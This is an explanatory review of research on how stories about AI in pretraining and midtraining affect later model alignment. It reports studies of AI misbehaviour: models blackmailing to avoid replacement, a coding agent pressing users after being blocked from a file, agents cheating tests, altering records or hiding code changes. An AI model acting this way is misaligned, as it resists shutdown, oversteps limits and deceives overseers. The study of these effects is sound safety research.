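The researchers had written about 2,800 stories of each kind for each of these questions, so the model might have learned the answers from them. But they wrote none for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook. On those questions, the aligned stories still cut misaligned choices from 40 to 6 per cent, while the misaligned stories made no difference.

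The benefit depended on the kind of story. Old novels rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, worked much less well than stories about the dilemmas in the test. Tice and colleagues suggest this may be because most of the text in novels is plot and scenery, or because small models can't apply a lesson from a low-stakes story to a high-stakes choice. The aligned stories lowered the model's scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy on a personality test, but barely changed the five main personality traits.

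### What remained after post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on about 260,000 pairs of answers, one better than the other. They also trained some versions on the stories only late, either during midtraining or in an extra billion tokens at the very end. The table gives the rate of misaligned choices on the article questions. The figures after post-training come from tests in which the researchers prompted the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

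| Text about AI | When the model read the stories | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | | 45% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | | 31% | 28% |
| Aligned stories added | Throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Aligned stories added | Midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
| Aligned stories added | Extra billion tokens | 1% | 9% |
| Misaligned stories added | Throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Misaligned stories added | Midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
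| Misaligned stories added | Extra billion tokens | 74% | 43% |

A model trained on aligned stories throughout was 36 percentage points ahead of the baseline before post-training and 25 points ahead afterwards, so about two thirds of the advantage survived. Using the stories only in midtraining gave about four fifths of the final benefit with a tenth of the stories. Developers can therefore try different stories on an existing model without repeating its pretraining.

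A model trained on the misaligned stories throughout ended up better than the baseline, at 21 per cent against 34, while a model trained on them only near the end ended up worse. If early text fixed dispositions the way evolution fixes instincts, the model trained on the stories throughout should have done worst.

Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained early on many examples of bad behaviour represents it more clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to remove. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the model's rate of misaligned choices had already dropped sharply early in midtraining, while it was still training on the stories. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model for each condition, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

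Other results are also reasons to be cautious about the aligned stories. With the same prompt, the publicly available OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters chose misaligned answers only 8 per cent of the time, so a model can do well on this test without the stories. The safety examples in Tice and colleagues' post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and may have done little to reduce power-seeking or deception. The stories also did not protect models from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful answers makes a model behave badly in general.

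### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

Tice and colleagues left out the reinforcement learning that developers now use to teach models to reason. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Tomek Korbak and co-authors, March 2026) describes a test closer to commercial practice. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' aligned stories (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of misaligned ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and question answering, using demonstrations and reinforcement learning. They left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide or exaggerate the effect of the stories.

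On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copy trained on aligned stories did best and the copy trained on misaligned stories did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and all three copies chose aligned answers much more often.

The order mostly disappeared in seven chat tests. These included real ChatGPT conversations that tend to provoke deception and a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The copy trained on aligned stories and the copy trained on misaligned stories did about equally well on five of the tests. Aligned stories helped more on the blackmail test, while misaligned stories helped more on a test of concern for human well-being. Both copies did at least as well as the copy trained without stories on every chat test.

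In the agent tests, a model could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding problems. OpenAI found no significant average difference between the three copies. In the chat and agent tests, additional reinforcement learning affected behaviour more than the stories did.

OpenAI suggests that stories of either kind may make misbehaviour more salient to a model, and so help it learn good behaviour faster during reinforcement learning. That would also fit the surprisingly good result Tice and colleagues got from the model they trained on misaligned stories throughout.

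| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch | Similar to o4-mini, already pretrained |
| Stories | 0.5 to 5.5 billion tokens, mixed with other text | 0.34 billion tokens, with no other text |
| Later training | Demonstrations and preferences, with some safety data | Demonstrations and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, without safety data |
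| Way of answering | Immediately | After written reasoning |
| Main tests | Two-option questions | Two-option questions, chats and agent tasks |

The results conflict less than they first appear to, because both teams found a lasting effect on the two-option questions. Tice and colleagues' models were too weak for realistic agent tests, where their aligned stories might also have made no difference.

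The smaller effect on the questions themselves has several possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have weakened what the stories taught, or reasoning before answering may have led all three copies to the same conclusion. The model without stories also did well already, which left less room for improvement. The amount of text is a less likely explanation, since half a billion tokens of stories at the end of training were enough for Tice and colleagues, though those tokens were a larger share of what their small models had read. Mixing in ordinary text usually helps a model keep its earlier abilities during extra training, and OpenAI did not do this.

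### Conflicting examples

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, September 2026) supports the idea that reinforcement learning is part of the reason. The researchers invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. A clerk can follow a charter that gives priority to qualified crews with the least recent work, or choose the cheapest crew. The researchers midtrained one copy of a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about clerks who followed the charter, and another copy on text about clerks who saved money.

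They then fine-tuned both copies on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the price pointed to the same crew. Both motives survived this training, which did not favour either one. When the charter and the price later pointed to different crews, the charter copy followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the other copy chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time.

The researchers next replaced 2 per cent of the assignments (164) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter copy now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the other copy chose the cheapest crew 46 per cent of the time.

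It looks as though a tiny amount of training defeated an enormous amount. But the remaining 8,028 assignments fitted both motives equally well, so all the evidence about which one to follow came from the 164. Suppose each of these was only 1.1 times as probable under the new motive. By Bayes' rule, together they would still multiply its odds by:

1.1¹⁶⁴ ≈ 6 million

This sensitivity to a few examples is a practical problem for developers, because real post-training often rewards some bad behaviour by mistake, such as passing a coding test without solving the problem.

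The change in the model's behavior was also hard to detect by asking it about its values. After the conflicting examples, the charter copy's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and a stated preference for following rules over making a profit, about as often as before.

Midtraining had less effect when reinforcement learning replaced the demonstrations, even when no examples conflicted. In a 26-billion-parameter model, midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. A version that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, and following an invented charter is a much simpler disposition than honesty.

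Other results from late 2026 are similarly mixed. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, found that midtraining could limit what a model with 120 billion parameters picked up from harmful examples, but the method didn't work reliably in models with 30 or 550 billion.

### An effect that appears only later

Two models can behave alike after fine-tuning and still respond differently to the next stage. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a partly trained model with a billion parameters and trained each on 500 million tokens of one kind of text, such as web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text described harmful requests and unsafe draft answers, with criticism of the drafts. All six copies then learned from the same set of demonstrations to refuse harmful requests.

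At that point the copies differed by only about one percentage point on refusals, general ability and following instructions. The researchers then trained them on preferences between ordinary answers and measured how much refusal each one lost:

erosion = refusal rate before − refusal rate after

The copy trained on web pages lost 32 percentage points, while the copy trained on safety text lost 24. Reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task produced a similar difference. Normative text, such as guidelines for how models should behave, gave little or no protection. The safety text made refusal more durable without making the model refuse more at first, so a test before the final stage would not have shown its benefit.

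The safety text had to come last and make up a large enough share of the training data. The 500 million tokens equalled about 1 per cent of the model's earlier training data, and the protection fell almost to zero when Lu and colleagues reduced the share to a few hundredths of a per cent. If protection depends on this share, a developer would need about 150 billion tokens of safety text to reach 1 per cent for a model the size of the largest K2-Horizon model.

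### Why a model might return to its pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that an aligned model tends to return to its pretrained behaviour, as a stretched spring tends to return to its original shape. They derive this tendency from the link between prediction and compression. A model that gives a token probability p can store it in −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. Training a model to predict text is therefore the same as training it to compress text.

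A model has limited room, so it compresses its data best by giving short codes to patterns that are common across all of it. Most of those patterns come from pretraining, because alignment data are so much smaller. Ji and colleagues compare this to a region that gets the most from its resources by investing in its big city before its villages. If developers then add a little new data, the model has to make room, and the alignment data lose more. In simplified form:

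Δγ_alignment / Δγ_pretraining ≈ |D_pretraining| / |D_alignment|

Here γ measures how badly the model compresses each dataset, Δγ is the increase in γ, and |D| is the size of the dataset. Olmo 3 used 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining and 45 billion for post-training, a ratio of about 130. Further training should then damage what the model learned in post-training about 130 times as much as what it learned in pretraining.

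The derivation assumes that a model compresses all its data together, so the order of training has no effect on its result. In practice, models are trained on one dataset after another, and Tice et al. and Lu et al. both found that the order mattered a great deal. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to how a particular model will change.

In the first of two tests of this idea, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models in three steps, saved each version and collected its answers. In all 27 comparisons, training a later version on an earlier version's answers gave a lower loss than training the earlier version on the later one's answers. They conclude that going back towards the pretrained model is easier than moving away from it. However, the earlier versions' answers may have been more predictable, and in one comparison the losses were nearly equal, at 0.1719 and 0.1721.

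In the other experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe answers started out safer, but they became unsafe faster and ended up less safe. The decline slowed after the initial drop, as Ji and colleagues would expect once a model was close to its pretrained behaviour. They found a similar pattern with positive and negative film reviews. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

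The unsafe answers pushed the models towards unsafe behaviour, so these results don't show that a model returns to its old behaviour by itself. As a more neutral test, Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programs. Rates of misaligned choices mostly stayed where post-training had left them, whether the pretraining was good or bad. Alignment therefore seems easy to undo with opposing examples, but unrelated training doesn't necessarily undo it.

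### Tracing cognitive biases

The best evidence that pretraining has a lasting effect on ordinary behaviour comes from cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate to one with a 10 per cent death rate. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether models get these biases from pretraining or from fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own usual instructions and on the other's, a method they call cross-tuning. It resembles the experiments in which Belyaev and Trut moved fox embryos between tame and aggressive mothers.

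The researchers measured 32 biases by comparing a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer to one designed to trigger the bias. For example, they asked how much of a budget to allocate, with or without first asking whether the model intended to allocate more than 74 per cent. They scored each bias from −1 to 1, where 0 meant no consistent effect. They trained every combination three times with different random seeds.

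Itzhak and colleagues found that models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. The average distance between models' bias scores was 1.18 when they had the same pretraining and 1.33 when they had different pretraining. It was 1.24 when they had the same fine-tuning data and 1.28 when they had different fine-tuning data. The groups still overlapped a lot. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

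The biases weren't always visible after pretraining alone. OLMo-7B scored close to zero on three of them before fine-tuning, but after its usual fine-tuning, one had risen to 0.53 and another had fallen to −0.32. On two biases where the original models had developed in opposite directions, most cross-tuned models kept the direction of their pretrained model. This is a little like the monkeys' readiness to fear snakes, which also showed only after the right experience. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so their pretraining data may not explain all of the difference.

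Reasoning training may have a stronger effect than the fine-tuning in that experiment. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares models with people in many psychology experiments. Pretrained models behaved more like people than post-trained models did in every type of experiment, and the gap was largest in reasoning and the psychology of language. The paper suggests that pretrained models pick up human shortcuts and biases, and that reasoning training replaces these by rewarding correct answers.

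### The dispute over self-fulfilling misalignment

If text about AI shapes models, people who publish warnings about dangerous AI could help to bring it about. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, rejects this criticism in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. The group thinks pretraining influences a model's values less than later training does. It points out that Claude mostly acts like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like the Terminator, and that Claude seems to share the company's interest in animal welfare, which is less common in internet text. The group adds that when models flatter users, it is usually because of what post-training rewarded.

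The group expects the influence of pretraining to shrink further as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. It cites an estimate that reasoning training would grow from 1–10 per cent of computing to half by 2026, but says it knows of no formal argument linking a stage's share of computing to its influence on a model's values. Baines and colleagues' 164 examples show that this link can be weak.

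More post-training wouldn't necessarily make a model safer. AI Futures Project worries that practice on hard problems will teach models to pursue success and power for their own sake. Its example is a Replit coding agent that kept trying to edit a file after its users had told it not to. When Replit blocked the agent's access to the file, the agent tried to persuade the users to make the change.

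The group also discusses a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude on fake documents. Claude was more likely to cheat on a difficult task if the documents said it often cheated. Even simple post-training on behaviour largely removed this tendency. The group therefore accepts that self-fulfilling misalignment can happen, but thinks it needs unusually prominent text and little later training. If it turned out to matter, developers could filter their data or add stories about good AIs.

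Tice and colleagues' results are some evidence against the first part of that argument. Their baseline model was trained on only the amount of AI text that normally appears on the web, and it still made more misaligned choices than the filtered model, by 14 percentage points before post-training and 6 afterwards. But their results support the proposed remedy, since adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Kyle O'Brien, a co-author, has written that the team chose not to make filtering a central recommendation. He considers self-fulfilling misalignment real but isn't sure it is the most important risk.

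One reader of AI Futures Project's essay objected that post-training can't cover every situation, and that a model may fall back on characters from pretraining in new ones. According to the persona selection account, those characters remain available after post-training. Claude's everyday behaviour is weak evidence about whether models fall back on them, because most of its conversations resemble the ones it was trained on. In OpenAI's agent tests, which were further from the training data, the stories made no consistent difference, though the model was trained on them only briefly, after pretraining.

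## How early training changes what later training teaches

Examples of good behaviour usually fit more than one motive. A model that learns to prefer cream cheese to Brie may have learned to prefer cheap things, American things, or only that kind of cheese. The examples fit all three, so which preference the model learns depends on what it was like before it saw them. Early training could therefore shape a model's values even if it has no visible effect on behaviour at the time.

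Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining*, using preferences about cheese. They wrote two versions of a model specification, the document in which a developer describes how a model should behave. Both contained the same cheese preferences, but one explained them by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things. They then trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a pretrained model from Meta, each on synthetic documents discussing a different version. Finally, they gave both copies identical fine-tuning on conversations about cheese.

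Afterwards the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese conversations covered none of these subjects. As a control, Li and colleagues gave other copies the documents and general instruction training but no cheese conversations. Those copies showed the intended values less strongly, so the documents and the cheese conversations seemed to work together.

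### Working out the odds

Bayes' rule gives a simple account of this result:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio of each example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the documents make the affordable explanation nine times as likely as the American one. A preference for cream cheese is equally probable under both, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 however many such examples there are. Suppose the developer then adds examples that are three times as probable under the American explanation, such as choosing an expensive American cheese over a cheap foreign one. The first brings the odds down to 3 to 1, the second makes them even, and the third puts the American explanation ahead.

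The cheese conversations can still strengthen a value if the model might have neither value. Suppose the affordable explanation starts at 9 per cent, the American one at 1 per cent and "neither" at 90 per cent. If the conversations are ten times as probable under either value as under neither, the proportions become 90 to 10 to 90. The affordable explanation has risen to 47 per cent and is still nine times as likely as the American one.

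Real training departs from this in several ways. In the shipping world invented by Baines and colleagues, a model could follow a charter or save money. The researchers replaced a tenth of the ambiguous examples with ones that favoured the charter and another tenth with ones that favoured the cheapest crew. If these two motives were the only possible explanations, opposing examples of equal strength should have cancelled out, but both midtrained motives weakened. The mixture may have taught the models a third policy of sometimes following the charter and sometimes saving money.

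After training on the 164 conflicting examples described earlier, the model that had read about the charter followed it less and less as doing so became more expensive, which looks more like a compromise between the motives than a simple swap. Whether the training used demonstrations or reinforcement learning also mattered, although neither method favoured either motive. Bayes' rule gives the same answer whatever order the evidence comes in, but what a network learns often depends on the order of its training examples. Gradient descent only reduces the loss on the current examples, so it can change the relative odds of explanations that fit those examples equally well.

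The cheese result itself is less dependable than it first appeared. Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models, including Llama, and calculated:

interaction = (both − cheese only) − (documents only − neither)

Each term measures how strongly a model expressed the value after that training. A positive result means the documents changed what the cheese conversations taught, beyond the documents' own effect. Of the twelve results (six models and two values), six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed the largest effect for American values but none for affordability. In three models, the documents about American values worked better without the cheese conversations than with them. Baines and colleagues used one training run for each case and had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring, which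 may explain part of the inconsistency.

### From cheese to blackmail

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem. In their test, a model working as a company's email agent learns from the emails that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this through harmful actions, such as leaking company data. They wrote a specification that explained how fear of termination can distort judgement, drawing partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations without any tools or emails. The table gives the rate of harmful actions.

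| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

After training on the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about one-fortieth as many fine-tuning examples to reach a given result. But this advantage can disappear with plenty of fine-tuning. With enough examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3 approached zero harmful actions whether or not it had been trained on the documents.

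The reasons in a specification seem to matter as well as its rules. Li and colleagues compared three specifications with the same five rules. After training on the bare rules, models sometimes reinterpreted their safety policies to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20 to 12 per cent when the specification added more detailed rules, and to 2 per cent when it explained the values behind the rules instead.

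Baines and colleagues reproduced the main result, then replaced some of the fine-tuning answers with ones that contradicted the specification. When 2 per cent of the answers were contradictory, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions rose from 6 to 31 per cent, still well below the 65 per cent they found without the documents. At 20 per cent, the rate returned to its level before either stage of training, although the same fine-tuning without the documents still gave a worse result. Qwen3 was far less sensitive, and returned to its original rate only when 80 per cent of the answers were contradictory. Midtraining can therefore offer some protection against bad examples, but the amount varies widely between models.

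Developers would most like midtraining to teach behaviour that they can't demonstrate, but the evidence that it can is weaker. Baines and colleagues demonstrated five of their charter's seven clauses during fine-tuning and covered the other two only in the midtraining documents. Midtraining on documents about the charter raised compliance with those two clauses from 19 to 53 per cent in their largest model, but only from 26 to 37 per cent in a model with 27 billion parameters. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone apply them. In a second experiment, with an invented programming language, fine-tuning on four of the language's rules made models less likely to use four others that had appeared only in documents.

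### Teaching Claude reasons

Anthropic has used similar methods on its own models. In 2025 its researchers found that Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail in fictional scenarios like the one above. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mostly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted largely of ordinary chats. They think that when the model was placed in the role of an agent, it treated the scenario as a dramatic story and fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in such stories. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

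Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like the test, in which the AI always behaved well, reduced its rate of harmful actions only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the answers also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Both sets of examples showed the right action, so the difference probably came from the reasoning.

The most efficient data consisted of conversations unlike the test, in which a user, rather than the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, which had cut the rate to about 1 per cent. They also gave the best overall result on a broader automated check for misaligned behaviour. The quality of the answers mattered a lot, because the rate was 19 per cent when Claude did not first rewrite them to fit its constitution,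 the document that sets out its intended character.

The advice was post-training data, but Kutasov and colleagues also changed the training before it. They trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, then on general chat examples. With a large, well-made set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

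To see whether such gains last, Kutasov and colleagues took four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had read the constitution documents, and gave them all reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Afterward, the three were still better than the version that hadn't read the documents. Most differences vanished in OpenAI's test, but that test rewarded reasoning tasks and left out safety training. The two results are compatible if midtrained values last when later rewards support them and fade when later rewards ignore them. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

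Good scores on the original scenarios are also limited evidence of good behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on similar scenarios and almost never chose blackmail. In unfamiliar situations, however, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. The Claude Haiku 4.5 system card, which Willison quotes, withholds full results because the model often remarked that it was being tested. In later simulated deployments, Anthropic found other failures, such as agents altering records or hiding a change to code.

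A team at Google DeepMind adapted these methods for Gemini 3 Flash. Midtraining improved results on most of the team's safety tests, but took many weeks to get working. Early versions could list the traits they had read about but did not show them in conversation. Fine-tuning was more reliable, though it could also teach the wrong lesson. One model trained on reasonable examples of asking for clarification asked for it even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

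### Confining a bad lesson

Early training might also limit what a model learns from bad examples. O'Brien and colleagues added a new token to a model's vocabulary and midtrained the model on 300 million tokens of documents. These documents described AIs that misbehave in a special mode marked by the new token and behave well otherwise. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, with instructions that placed it in that mode.

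Outside the mode, the 120-billion-parameter model gave dangerous advice 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a model not trained on the documents. On broader tests of misbehaviour, the rates were 17 and 41 per cent. The midtrained model still learned harmless features of the same examples, such as answering in German. But prompts that resembled the fine-tuning instructions brought back some of the misbehaviour even without the token. A simpler method, openly instructing the model to give harmful advice during fine-tuning, reduced dangerous advice further.

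### Critical periods in networks

In animals, the timing of an experience can matter as much as its content. If a kitten can't see through one eye during its first months, its vision may never fully recover. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, found something similar in image classifiers. They blurred every training picture for the first part of training, then switched to sharp pictures for another 160 passes through the data. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never caught up with one trained only on sharp pictures, and its error rate could be up to three times as high.

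The harm depended on the kind of disturbance. Turning the pictures upside down did no lasting harm. Random noise did less damage than blur, probably because a network learns from blurred pictures that fine detail doesn't exist, but learns nothing about pictures from noise. Achille and colleagues also measured how strongly the network's output depended on its weights. This dependence rose quickly early in training and then fell, and the network was most vulnerable to blur around the time the dependence was high. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found critical periods in much simpler networks, and linked them to depth and to competition between sources of information. Critical periods therefore don't require a biological timetable.

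Language models don't always have a critical period for learning language. People find a second language harder to learn after childhood, and adults who move abroad rarely lose their first. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, trained models on one language and then another. The models learned the second language at least as well when it came later, and they forgot the first. They showed both human patterns only when the researchers began penalizing changes to important weights partway through training.

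### Whether values have a window

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) argues that it may already be too late for deep alignment by the time post-training begins, and that developers should build in values from the first token. Some of the same researchers tested this idea in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026). They inserted short first-person reflections, based on a constitution, into about a tenth of their pretraining documents. They trained one 3-billion-parameter model on these reflections throughout its 500 billion tokens of training, and another on the same reflections only in the final stage.

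After identical post-training, the first model chose the risky option in moral dilemmas about 19 percentage points less often than the second. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest among its values, while the second ranked learning and creativity highest, as models without any reflections did. In smaller models with less training, the gap on the dilemmas was only about 4 points. Late reflections were enough to make a model resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safety training.

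This is the best evidence so far that timing matters for values, but it doesn't establish a critical period. The first model was trained on reflections throughout, so the experiment compares continuous exposure with late exposure. Training a model on reflections only at the start would be a better test. Achille and colleagues also gave their networks a long time to recover, whereas Minder and colleagues didn't test whether more reflections at the end, or reinforcement learning, would have closed the gap. When they trained their finished models further on chemistry text, values weakened in all of them but remained stronger in the models with early reflections.

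Other studies don't point to a single best time. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their aligned stories by adding them late. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) started adding safety data, such as refusals, at different points in pretraining. With ordinary sampling, models were safest when this began 20 or 60 per cent of the way through, but starting from the beginning was best with a search method that discards text the model itself flags as harmful. Starting earlier also meant more safety data in total, so the comparison doesn't isolate timing.

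Early exposure may affect how long a lesson lasts more than how well it is first learned. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, mixed text about music into the pretraining of some small models, then trained all of them on music until they stopped improving. The models then predicted music text almost equally well, but after further training on chemistry, those with early exposure had forgotten less. With the total amount of music text held constant, early exposure gave the same advantage in retention, though the models were slightly worse at music at first. This experiment tested knowledge rather than values, but the result fits the lasting lead of Minder and colleagues' early models.

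Researchers have not found a critical period for dispositions in language models like the one for sight in kittens. Developers can still change a model's behaviour late in training, often with few examples. But early training may affect how easily a value is elicited and how well it lasts.

### How far this resembles prepared learning

Laboratory monkeys learned to fear snakes, but not flowers, from films of a frightened monkey. Midtraining can similarly determine which lesson a model takes from an experience. The closest parallel is in Minder and colleagues' dilemmas, where early reflections helped only if post-training used answers written in the same spirit. Likewise, a monkey shows no sign of being ready to learn a fear of snakes until it has seen another monkey afraid of one.

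The monkeys' readiness had almost all of its effect through the kind of interaction that Baines and colleagues calculated, since the monkeys had no fear without the films. But the cheese documents often shifted a model's values by themselves, which is ordinary teaching. They also stated the intended value in words, whereas evolution seems only to have made one association easier to learn than another.

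The monkeys' bias may also be harder to overcome than a midtrained motive, which 164 examples were enough to reverse. The comparison is uneven, because nobody tried to overcome the monkeys' bias with thousands of examples of frightening flowers. But a monkey's experience can't change the genes behind its bias, so the next generation still inherits it. A model's readiness is stored in the same weights that fine-tuning adjusts, so later training can gradually remove it.
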